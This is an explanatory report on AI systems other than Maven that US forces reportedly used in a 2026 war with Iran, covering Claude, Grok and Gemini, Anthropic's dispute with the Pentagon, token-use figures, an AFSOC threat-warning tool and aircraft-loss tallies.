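# AI systems other than Maven that US forces used in the 2026 Iran war

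## The war and the kinds of AI used in it

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, runs the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, under Admiral Brad Cooper. The campaign has involved artificial intelligence since its first week. Most public discussion has been about the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and rank targets. Other AI tools reported in the war include language models such as Claude, software that passed warnings to aircrews, transport planning tools, cheap attack drones, uncrewed boats, and small drones that destroy other drones.

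### Course of the war

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). On 8 April, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Some 4,000 of these were "dynamic", meaning that they appeared after aircraft had taken off. Both figures come from the Pentagon's own account, the U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). Dynamic targets are relevant to the use of AI because staff have only minutes to gather and check information about them. In May, Cooper (2026) gave a figure of "over 13,500 strikes" in *Statement from Adm. Brad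 Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*, but this counts strikes rather than targets, and one target can take several strikes. Thirteen American service members died in the operation. Officials in Iran had counted at least 1,300 dead there by the middle of March.

A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but both sides broke it repeatedly. In June there was a new exchange of strikes, as well as a memorandum of understanding aimed at ending the war. On 12 July, US forces launched another wave of strikes after Iran had declared the Strait of Hormuz closed and hit a Cyprus-flagged commercial ship (Raufoglu, *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz*). President Trump reinstated a naval blockade at about the same time, and by 24 July the strikes had reached their thirteenth night (Hilotin and Vasundharadevi, 2026, *US-Iran war*).

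*US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that the two governments were negotiating in early November and that Trump called renewed US attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress. By 6 December the talks had stalled. The two countries were still trading strikes, though far less intensely than in March, and the blockade of Iran's ports was still in force, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On 4 December the pilot of an American F-16 had to eject near the strait, and CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Most of what officials have said about AI, however, dates from the spring and concerns the 38 days of heavy bombing.

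### What "AI" covers

Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told NPR on 15 March that US forces were using AI "across the gamut" (KUNR, *How the U.S. is using AI in the war in Iran*, 2026). She named natural language processing, large language models and computer vision, which she said help with everything from decision support to autonomy. Her examples were logistics, judging when a plane needs maintenance, combining data from different sensors, getting information from separate systems to the people fighting, and making drones better able to travel to a location by themselves.

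Kahn named kinds of use rather than individual systems, except for Claude, Anthropic's language model. Rascoe brought up Claude in a question about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and Kahn said it was in use in the war. Her list therefore shows where AI might be used but doesn't establish that a particular tool did a particular job.

Rascoe also asked whether AI was deciding who lives and who dies. "Not at this moment, no," Kahn said. When Rascoe asked how anyone could know that, Kahn pointed to the way the military integrates AI into its work but gave no example. She then conceded that this integration makes it hard to tell "where the AI starts and where the AI stops". Kahn is an informed outsider, and her judgement agrees with what CENTCOM's commander had said four days earlier, but neither offered evidence that a third party could check.

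The techniques on Kahn's list are all used in civilian life too. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can summarise, answer questions and write drafts. People use one when they ask a chatbot which messages in a long email thread still need a reply. Natural language processing is the older, broader term for software that handles human language, including phone dictation. Computer vision identifies objects in images. A phone uses it to group photographs of the same child, and an intelligence unit can use it to find vehicles in hours of drone video.

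Data fusion means combining reports from different sensors and databases into one picture, as a traffic app does when it merges phone locations and drivers' accident reports into a single map. A decision support system gathers, sorts or summarises information for a person who then decides, much as a flight-comparison site ranks tickets for a traveller to choose from. The ranking can shape the decision even though a person formally makes it, because few people look far down a list.

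Predictive maintenance may be among the most common military uses of AI. Many cars now estimate when their oil will need changing based on how they are driven, and an air force can do something similar with engine parts. Scott Bade, a technology analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) that most military AI is bureaucratic and operational, and that the Pentagon uses it largely for maintenance, logistics and moving supplies. He was describing the Pentagon as a whole and gave no count for the Iran campaign.

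### What Maven does

Maven combines several of these techniques in one product. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have computers sort through video footage and other data, and the company Palantir built the current system. The software shows battlefield data, intelligence reports and surveillance footage on one map and uses AI to detect possible targets. Claude works inside it and, according to GZERO Media, recommends what to hit and with which weapon, but a person makes the final decision.

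Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that 170 information sources flow into Maven. He was speaking at *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held more than three months into the war. He said Maven's core is still the computer vision of the early project, which detects, classifies and tracks objects. He thought it fair to ask how much of the rest is AI and how much is ordinary data correlation and fusion.

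Maven is used for targeting, whereas programs that plan cargo movements and guidance systems inside drones do other jobs. Some systems are not fully separate from Maven. Claude is a separate product that also runs within Maven, and other tools share Maven's platform or send data to it.

### Remote control, fixed routes and autonomy

Kahn's description of drones travelling to a location by themselves could fit two different kinds of machine, and this ambiguity causes much confusion about "AI drones".

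With remote control, a person steers the vehicle over a radio link. The vehicle needs no AI, and the operator loses control if an enemy jams the link. With automatic route-following, someone enters the coordinates before launch and the machine flies there on a fixed programme, with no one steering. The standard example is Iran's Shahed-136, a cheap long-range drone that carries an explosive and destroys itself on impact. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the Council on Foreign Relations panel, said that preprogrammed drones like this carried out the bulk of Iran's attacks. Shanahan added that, as far as anyone could tell, they had no AI capability. They still did serious damage, including to Qatar's gas facilities.

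AI-based autonomy begins when a machine uses its own sensors to work out what to do next. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers around a chair has a little of it. In an attack drone, McAuliffe said, AI can make navigation more precise and improve guidance just before impact. Still more autonomy would let a group of drones coordinate among themselves as a swarm. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the third panellist, warned against calling it a swarm when one operator controls five or ten drones at once, as happens in Ukraine. He knew of no true AI-enabled swarm anywhere. Feldstein saw growing use of AI in drones in Ukraine but, when the moderator asked, said it had not reached the battlefield in Iran.

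General Caine had given a different impression early in the war. He told reporters that US forces had many autonomous systems and drones with "smart AI aspects", according to GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*. The two statements may be compatible, because Caine did not say which systems he meant or what the AI in them did. A modest navigation aid would fit his description.

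How a vehicle moves is also separate from who chooses what it attacks. A drone may navigate to an area by itself but still wait for a person to approve the strike, which is called having a human "in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the machine proceeds unless the person watching intervenes. Shanahan considered the most important distinction to be whether a weapon selects its own target or attacks a coordinate that someone gave it. Pentagon policy permits weapons that select their own targets but requires extra senior reviews for them.

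### What CENTCOM has confirmed

Cooper made his best-known statement on AI in a video on 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, by which time US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. He said his staff were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift vast amounts of data so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. The tools could "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot it. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not name any of the systems.

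His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, had given Bloomberg slightly more detail the week before. He said AI did the initial screening of incoming data, which left human analysts free for verification and higher-level analysis. He too declined to name the tools or the companies behind them. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, Cooper said he had met teams who used AI "every single day" and that humans were always in the loop, IANS reported in *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. These statements establish that CENTCOM used AI to filter information, but neither man said in them which processes shrank from days to seconds, or how anyone timed them.

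CENTCOM's published equipment lists cover hardware and leave out all software, so a tool's absence from them doesn't show whether US forces used it. The 12 March edition of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) runs from B-1 bombers to cargo aircraft and includes LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone, and "counter-drone systems" of no stated type. Maven is missing from the sheets, as the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) pointed out. The 12 March and 6 April editions both end with "and special capabilities we can't list here!", which need not refer to AI.

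AI's role is even less clear in cyber operations and electronic warfare (the jamming and deceiving of radars and radios). Caine said space and cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks, and CENTCOM lists several electronic warfare aircraft, but no official is known to have confirmed that AI played a part in either.

### Three questions for every system

General claims like Cooper's are easier to judge when one asks what each system did, what it replaced, and what evidence shows its effect.

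To establish what a system did, researchers need evidence of a task that someone used it for during the war. A contract or fact sheet entry shows only that the military had the system or was paying for it. Looking for the task also helps researchers spot loose uses of the term "AI", which a press release can apply to a drone that flies to preset coordinates or a database that merges two lists.

It is harder to find out what the AI replaced, and officials seldom volunteer this information. By referring to "hours and sometimes even days", Cooper implied that people used to do the same work slowly. Bade described a different case, in which the military held data that it "couldn't use because it didn't have the capacity to analyze it". Software that analyzes such data does work that nobody was doing before, so the gain depends on whether the data was worth analyzing. It is similarly unclear whether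 a cheap drone is used in place of an expensive missile or in addition to it.

Results for the whole campaign are poor evidence of how well any one tool worked. Caine told reporters on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent since the start of the operation and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. In a video the next day, Cooper praised AI and spoke of a "drastic" fall in Iranian attacks. But bombers, fighters and ships had been hitting launch sites for ten days, and the percentages don't show how much of the decline was due to software rather than the bombing.

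Separating them would require a comparison. Shanahan wanted the military's postwar review to compare the performance of humans, machines, and the two working together. Feldstein said he did not know the targeting error rate in the Iran war, and that it was either classified or had never been calculated. Without such a comparison, the evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from commanders about their own campaign and companies about their own products.

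## Language models: Claude, Grok and Gemini

A military headquarters receives reports from units, analysts' write-ups of drone footage and lawyers' comments on proposed strikes, which staff officers summarize for a commander who has a few minutes to read. A language model can do part of this reading and drafting. Officials and journalists have linked Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to the US military during the Iran war. The evidence for what each model did is very uneven.

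### What goes in and what comes out

The user types a question and supplies material to work from, such as a folder of intelligence reports. A Pentagon spokesperson said Maven can sift vast libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

A language model can also take in the full list of thousands of detections that computer vision software produces and look for patterns over time. Sean Batir, once Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described this use to the journalist Katrina Manson and added that models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on Manson's book for Batir's account and for a claim by an unnamed official at the geospatial agency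 that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS cites no test to support either figure.

Palantir connects language models to Maven through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). One AIP tool answers questions about documents that a user uploads, and another lets staff set up assistants for particular jobs. Maven also has a feature for foreign disclosure, which includes a policy library that runs on a language model. Foreign disclosure is the slow process of deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received proposed courses of action and moved parts of the plan forward in the same window. Palantir had invented the scenario and was still planning the features, so the demonstration doesn't show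 what CENTCOM's staff did in March.

If the source material is out of date, the summary will be wrong however good the model is. A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and that a fence had gone up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) recounted that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change, and did not trace the mistake to a language model. But a model summarising the same outdated data would have repeated the error in clear, confident prose.

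Language models also add errors. A model writes its answer one token (about three quarters of a word) at a time, choosing what is likely to come next, and it can state something that appears in no source as fluently as something that appears in all of them, which engineers call hallucination. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a set of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the Pentagon promised that its version of Gemini, which has this feature and can also check Google Search, "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". Retrieval is less effective against omissions. A summary can leave out the one report that casts doubt on the rest, and a reader who never opens the originals has no way to notice.

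That leaves the human reader as the last check, and people disagree about how well this works at wartime speed. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, as arguing that adding AI multiplies the degree of error "by orders of magnitude". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that people and machines both make mistakes when working alone and that the right team of both would "drastically reduce the errors", but neither he nor Jones gave an error rate.

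### Claude inside Maven

Claude reached classified networks before its rivals. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring the model to those networks through AIP. In an analysis published after the war began, CSIS found that Anthropic had so far supplied all of Maven's language model functions. The Pentagon has also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

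In the first week of the war, the Washington Post reported that Maven had used Claude during the first 24 hours of strikes. The News carried the story in *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which described the most advanced AI the American military had ever used in warfare. According to The Decoder's summary of the Post's report, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance.

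"The system" here means Maven with Claude in it, and such reports make it hard to tell which part did what. Defense One argued that Claude is an add-on. Maven could fuse data and assess bomb damage before any language model existed, and Palantir's platform was offering other models before Claude arrived on the Pentagon's classified networks. Drawing on the Economist's Shashank Joshi, Defense One said Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules and gives the operator a simpler way to work with them, but doesn't recommend targets directly. GZERO Media, by contrast, said Claude recommended what to hit and with which weapon.

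Maven's design supports Defense One's account. CSIS describes computer vision models that label possible targets and a separate algorithm that ranks the aircraft or weapons available for a strike, and neither job needs a language model. But an interface can be hard to distinguish from an adviser. In a March 2026 example from Palantir, an AIP assistant used detections from drone sensors to recommend possible next steps. If an officer asks such an assistant which sites deserve attention first, the list it returns is a kind of recommendation, even if other software found every site on it.

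The Post's story drew so much attention partly because the government had just banned Claude. On 27 February, the day before the bombing began, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products. The phase-out covered the military's use of Claude in the attack, although Angelo, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the military used it despite Trump's order.

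The exception had a practical reason. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," said Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He explained that fitting a new model into classified systems takes a lot of work. The Post's sources said that Claude would stay until the Pentagon had a replacement, Responsible Statecraft reported. In March the government had to acknowledge that the war effort still relied on Claude, according to a June AFP report on Space War, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

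It is unclear how long Claude remained in Maven after that. AFP wrote in June that Claude had "initially" powered the programme. But in a brief that the California court considered in August, government lawyers still pointed out that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In talks that began in autumn 2025, the company gave up most of the remaining limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal operations by itself, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that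 the Pentagon makes military decisions, said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department switch suppliers if it wished.

The Pentagon answered that the law sets the limits on what the military does, and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth demanded a contract covering "all lawful uses" and said no vendor would hold a veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the department before any sanctions that the company had no objection to it.

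Neither limit seems to have prevented the work in Iran that journalists described. That work involved foreign intelligence, and officials insist that people approve every strike.

Michael's memo of 2 March, the main justification for labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In court, Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it and can't see what users type, and the government did not rebut this. The government then turned to a narrower concern, that Anthropic might one day deliver a sabotaged new version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and government lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

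Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown analyst, told NPR in March that she saw the affair as a breakdown of trust. Similarly, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that by August "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government's lawyers still relied on. Kahn's reading also explains how Michael could call Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo and then, two days later, on 4 March, email Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

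The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon acted under two different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the older statute. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other statute. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). When the same court refused to suspend that designation in April, it was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

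On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November, while the request was still pending, that the court would probably grant it. Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to keep Claude in Maven, because even Lin's, the more favourable to Anthropic, leaves the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

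### Grok and the 2,000 targets

The most specific official claim about any language model in the war comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI over the gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. The NAACP says 59 turbines are running without permits in nearby Southaven, Mississippi. xAI says the turbines don't need permits because they are temporary and mobile. On 15 June the Justice Department filed a brief supporting xAI, arguing that the suit threatened national security because it could cut off power to AI that supports military operations. It submitted a sworn statement from Stanley as evidence.

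The Debrief's *Musk's AI Chatbot Helped U.S. Forces Fire Missiles* (2026) quoted Stanley as writing that "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. He presented this as proof of the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", the government version of Grok.

MSS is the Maven Smart System, and "frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced AI models. Stanley was therefore crediting the 2,000 strikes to procedures in Maven that use such models, and he added at the end that Grok made them efficient. Later accounts gave Grok a larger role. According to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*, the Justice Department wrote in its brief that the military used Grok to aid in the strikes. The Debrief then wrote that Grok had fired thousands of missiles, which nothing in Stanley's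 sentence supports.

Stanley's sworn statement confirms that the military deployed Grok in systems including Maven, where it supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". When Grok was added to Maven remains uncertain. By the first days of March, xAI had a deal to put Grok on classified systems. But CSIS, in the analysis that named Anthropic as Maven's supplier to date, thought it unclear which competitor's model, if any, would join Claude there. If Stanley's 96 hours fell at the start of the war, Grok may have been new to Maven at the time or may not yet have been added.

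Stanley didn't specify which 96 hours he meant, and no CENTCOM total is available for exactly the first four days. According to official totals, US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 5,500 by 11 March. At an even pace, they would have hit roughly 2,300 by the end of the fourth day. If Stanley meant the opening of the campaign, his 2,000 targets were most of what US forces struck in that time. A later four-day period is possible but would have been unusually busy, since the average over the 38 days was about 1,370 targets every four days.

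A number that large seems to reflect Maven's workload rather than Grok's contribution to it. Claude was in the same software then, and the press had already tied the first 1,000 targets to Claude. Stanley's sentence doesn't specify which steps each model performed or how much longer the work would have taken without that model, and without those details the same strikes can't be evidence for both.

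In testimony to Congress a month earlier, *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) credited Maven and a database project, the War Data Platform, with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets, and named no language model. He described Grok as essential only later, when a court was considering the electricity supply of xAI, the company that makes it. Even then, he described xAI as one of three providers equipped for long-term work on Secret and Top Secret networks, so by his own count the Pentagon had two others. His oath makes his statement that Grok was running in Maven more credible, but it adds much less to a phrase like "made possible", a judgement that is hard to prove false.

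### Gemini and GenAI.mil

Far more people in the US military have access to Gemini than to Maven. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its civilian staff, contractors and troops could use commercial chatbots. Google's Gemini for Government was the first one available. By May 2026 the site had more than 1.2 million users, Stanley told Congress, and the department had deployed over 60,000 AI agents (assistants for particular tasks) through it.

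The site is approved for material up to "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, at a standard the Pentagon calls Impact Level 5. For example, a supply officer can ask Gemini to compare unclassified spare parts orders. Users may not enter classified material such as target lists, and that rule alone keeps the site out of most strike planning.

In January, Hegseth announced that Grok would join Gemini on the Pentagon's networks and promised leading AI models "on every unclassified and classified network" very soon, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). Grok took more than seven months to reach GenAI.mil, arriving on 31 August, according to SecureWorld (2026). Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that ChatGPT was added in the same batch of launches.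 By then, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the site, the Department of War announced. Both models were added almost five months after the April ceasefire, so neither can have been used through GenAI.mil during the 38 days of heavy bombing. Grok was, however, in use in Maven's targeting software at least two months before ordinary Pentagon employees could use it on GenAI.mil.

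Gemini was available on GenAI.mil throughout the war, and the site had so many users that someone working on the campaign very likely used it to draft an email or check a regulation. But no official has described such a case in the department's announcements about the site. In his May testimony, Stanley discussed Maven and the War Data Platform when he described the Iran campaign, and listed GenAI.mil much later among office projects. The closest he came to linking it with combat was mentioning agents that give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", and he didn't connect them to Iran.

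CSIS noted that Google has also agreed to supply its technology on classified networks, and more than 600 of its employees have demanded that it stay out of classified work. The agreement makes later use possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone used Gemini against Iran.

### Twenty billion tokens a day

The largest figure cited for AI use in the war is 20 billion tokens a day, or about 15 billion words. The Pentagon spokesperson who talked to Breaking Defense said daily use reached about that level "at one point", so the figure is a peak. The article's subheading attributes the tokens to "DoD users", but the text lists the figure among statistics for Maven, alongside month-to-month rises of 38 percent in the system's unclassified use and 89 percent in its classified use. The figure therefore probably counts Maven's language model traffic from users across the whole US military, on both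 unclassified and classified networks. That would include people in commands with no part in the war and exclude GenAI.mil.

Stanley put Maven's users at more than 50,000. Split evenly among 50,000 users, 20 billion tokens in a day would be 400,000 each, well above the 250,000 that Breaking Defense gave as the limit for a heavy civilian user who writes code with AI. People typing questions are unlikely to account for that. Token counts usually include what a model reads as well as what it writes, so software that feeds in long reports automatically, or an agent that rereads the same file at each step of a task, can use a very large number of tokens with little human involvement.

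The growth figures are hard to reconcile. The spokesperson said that peak daily token use had risen by 4,425 percent, or about 45-fold, which implies an earlier peak of about 440 million tokens. Stanley told Congress of an "eight-fold surge in daily AI data consumption". He didn't define the term, so he may have been comparing averages rather than peaks, or measuring something other than tokens.

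Either way, the count measures only how much the computers processed. Fifteen billion words could contain thousands of useful summaries or the same few documents repeated many times. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what this activity had produced in the Iran conflict, and the published total isn't broken down by model, command or task.

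## Software that sent threat warnings to aircrews

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC), told senators that a small team had used AI "bots" in the Iran war to downgrade Top Secret intelligence to Secret and send it to aircrews whose planes and drones were in danger. He said the software did in two or three seconds what took people 20 to 30 minutes. He also said the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", a claim that is much harder to check.

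### Conley's testimony

Conley was speaking on 12 May 2026 to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Elissa Slotkin had asked him and three other special operations commanders for specific examples of AI their forces were already using. The full exchange is in the committee's *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command* (2026).

AFSOC had set up the team "to do something completely different", Conley said. On the first day of the war, the team realised that MQ-9 Reapers and other aircraft were at risk. Crews fly the Reaper, a large drone that carries cameras and missiles, from ground control stations. The team used AI tools to automate delivery of "top-secret, national-level intel" to these stations and to the cockpits of crewed aircraft. Conley, who did not use the word "warning", said the purpose was to give crews a better picture of the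 battlefield, and he measured the result in aircraft saved.

It isn't clear when the tool started working. Seck (2026) reported in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* that it had been in use since the first day of the war, but in the transcript, the first day is when the team noticed the danger. Conley credited the tool with saving aircraft "over the last 60 days" when the war was 73 days old. Taken literally, that puts the start around 13 March, though he may have been rounding. Seck also wrote that "nine crew members" used the bots, but this looks like a mishearing of "an MQ-9 crew" and isn't evidence of the team's size.

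Conley didn't name a product or company, or mention Maven. A "bot" could be a language model that reads a report and writes a short alert, or a simpler program that copies a threat's position and type into a new message. Either could finish in three seconds. DeBlanc's *AI Bootcamp readies Air Commandos for next-gen advantage* reports that AFSOC has also begun running "AI Bootcamps" that teach its staff to streamline routine tasks, but no one has said publicly whether the team learned its methods there.

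### From Top Secret report to cockpit

Conley gave the starting point, the end point and the total time, but not the steps in between, which can only be inferred from general background on how the US military moves information between classification levels.

Classification rules prevent anyone from simply forwarding the original report to aircrews. The US government marks information Top Secret if its release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret if the damage would be "serious". Each level has its own computer networks. Cockpit displays and the data links that feed them generally carry Secret information at most, partly because an enemy can capture a downed aircraft and its crew.

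Information about a threat is often less sensitive than how an agency learned it. If a satellite picks up a signal from an Iranian missile battery, the aircrew needs to know the battery's location and type and how recent the information is, but not that an American satellite can detect that signal. Iran would very much want to know about that capability.

Conley said that people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get such intelligence to a crew. He didn't break that time down, but in general an analyst has to read the report, check which parts the rules allow at Secret level and rewrite them without the source. The new text then goes through a controlled gateway between the two networks, and someone has to work out which aircraft are close enough to need it.

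Conley said the tool's bots put the intelligence "down to a secret level" and into the cockpit within "two to three seconds from detect". He didn't explain how. One obvious way would be to approve a message format in advance, with room only for a position, a threat type and a time, and let software fill it in. That would be safer than having a language model summarise a whole Top Secret report, because the model might keep a phrase that reveals the source. Even a bare warning can reveal something, because Iranian commanders may guess that someone is monitoring their signals if American drones turn around seconds after Iran switches on a radar.

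Conley said the team had put humans "on the loop instead of in the process the whole time". Three seconds is too short for a person to read each message, check it against the rules and approve it. People presumably set the rules beforehand, watch the messages go out and stop the software if something goes wrong, though a bad message may reach a cockpit before they do. The software releases only information without individual approval, and the pilot or the Reaper's crew still decides whether to turn away or carry on.

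A warning also helps only if the crew believes it. Several years ago the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested AI assistants in fighter cockpits, and at least one pilot switched his off because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Crews would quickly learn to ignore the tool if it gave false alarms, and Conley gave no figure for them.

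Major General Peter Huntley, who leads the Marine Corps' special operations forces and also spoke at the hearing, was still working on a related problem. He wanted to combine Top Secret, Secret and partners' data on one display and pass it to a network that directs strikes. "We are not there yet," he said. His project was much broader than Conley's. If Conley's tool only had to pass on the location of threats, it would have been much simpler to build, which may be how a small team could build it during a war.

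### How far a Reaper flies in 20 minutes

A Reaper cruises at about 230 miles per hour (370 km/h). It would fly about 77 to 115 miles in the 20 to 30 minutes that a threat warning took to reach the crew without the tool, and 200 to 300 metres in the two or three seconds it took with the tool. A fighter cruising at 500 miles per hour would go more than twice as far in the same time.

Suppose a missile battery can hit aircraft up to 30 miles away, and its operators switch on the radar just as a Reaper enters that range on a course directly over the battery. The drone needs about 16 minutes to cross the 60-mile danger zone. A warning that takes 20 minutes would reach the Reaper's crew after the drone had left the zone or been hit, while one that takes three seconds would arrive when the drone was still at the edge and could turn back.

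Faster warnings help much less against a battery that has not moved since the day before, because planners can route aircraft around it before takeoff. They help most against launchers that move or radars that come on unexpectedly. Conley's timing also ended when the message arrived. The crew still had to read it and react, and a Reaper is slow to get out of the way.

All of this depends on a working connection. In *Statement for the Record*, his written testimony for the same hearing, Conley (2026) mentioned an unexpected communications outage during combat operations that his staff in Florida took hours to work around. He didn't say whether the outage affected the warnings.

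### Did the tool save aircraft?

"We have data that indicates that we have saved a lot of aircraft," Conley told the senators. He didn't say what the data were, how many aircraft he meant or what counted as a save, and Slotkin moved on to the next general without asking. AFSOC has not published the data since, and Conley's written statement doesn't mention the tool.

The day after the hearing, the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for Congress, published its first list of American aircraft lost or damaged in the war. It included 42 aircraft, 25 of them drones (Scanlon, 2026, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*). By 5 October, the total had reached 81, including 49 drones, according to the updated edition of *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

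Most of the crewed aircraft on the list were damaged or lost in ways that no warning about Iranian air defences could have prevented, so these numbers are not strong evidence against the claim that the tool saved many aircraft.

| What happened | 13 May | 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian strikes hit them on the ground | 6 | 15 |
| US forces destroyed them during rescue missions | 2 | 6 |
| Friendly fire | 3 | 3 |
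| Crashes and incidents with no reported enemy fire | 2 | 3 |
| Shot down or damaged on missions over or near Iran | 4 | 5 |
| **All crewed aircraft** | **17** | **32** |
| **Drones** | **25** | **49** |
| **Total** | **42** | **81** |

Only four aircraft on the May list could plausibly have benefited from the warnings: an F-15E, an F-35A, an A-10 and a rescue helicopter, all shot down or damaged on missions. The friendly-fire losses were three F-15Es that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down. Iran hit five tanker aircraft and a radar plane while they were parked at a Saudi air base. Aircraft listed as damaged may have had only light damage, like eight of the F-15s that the researchers added by October, which went back into service.

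The drones are the more relevant comparison, but the list gives the least detail about them. It includes 45 Reapers but gives no cause for any of them, so some may have crashed for technical reasons. It also doesn't separate AFSOC's Reapers from those flown by the rest of the Air Force, and Conley didn't say whether all of their crews received the warnings.

The list is incomplete. Its compilers rely on news reports and official statements and have no access to classified damage assessments. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cautioned in May that the figures might change because of secrecy, continuing combat and uncertainty over who or what caused a loss. The Aviationist's *Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft Damaged* (2026) pointed to "some notable omissions".

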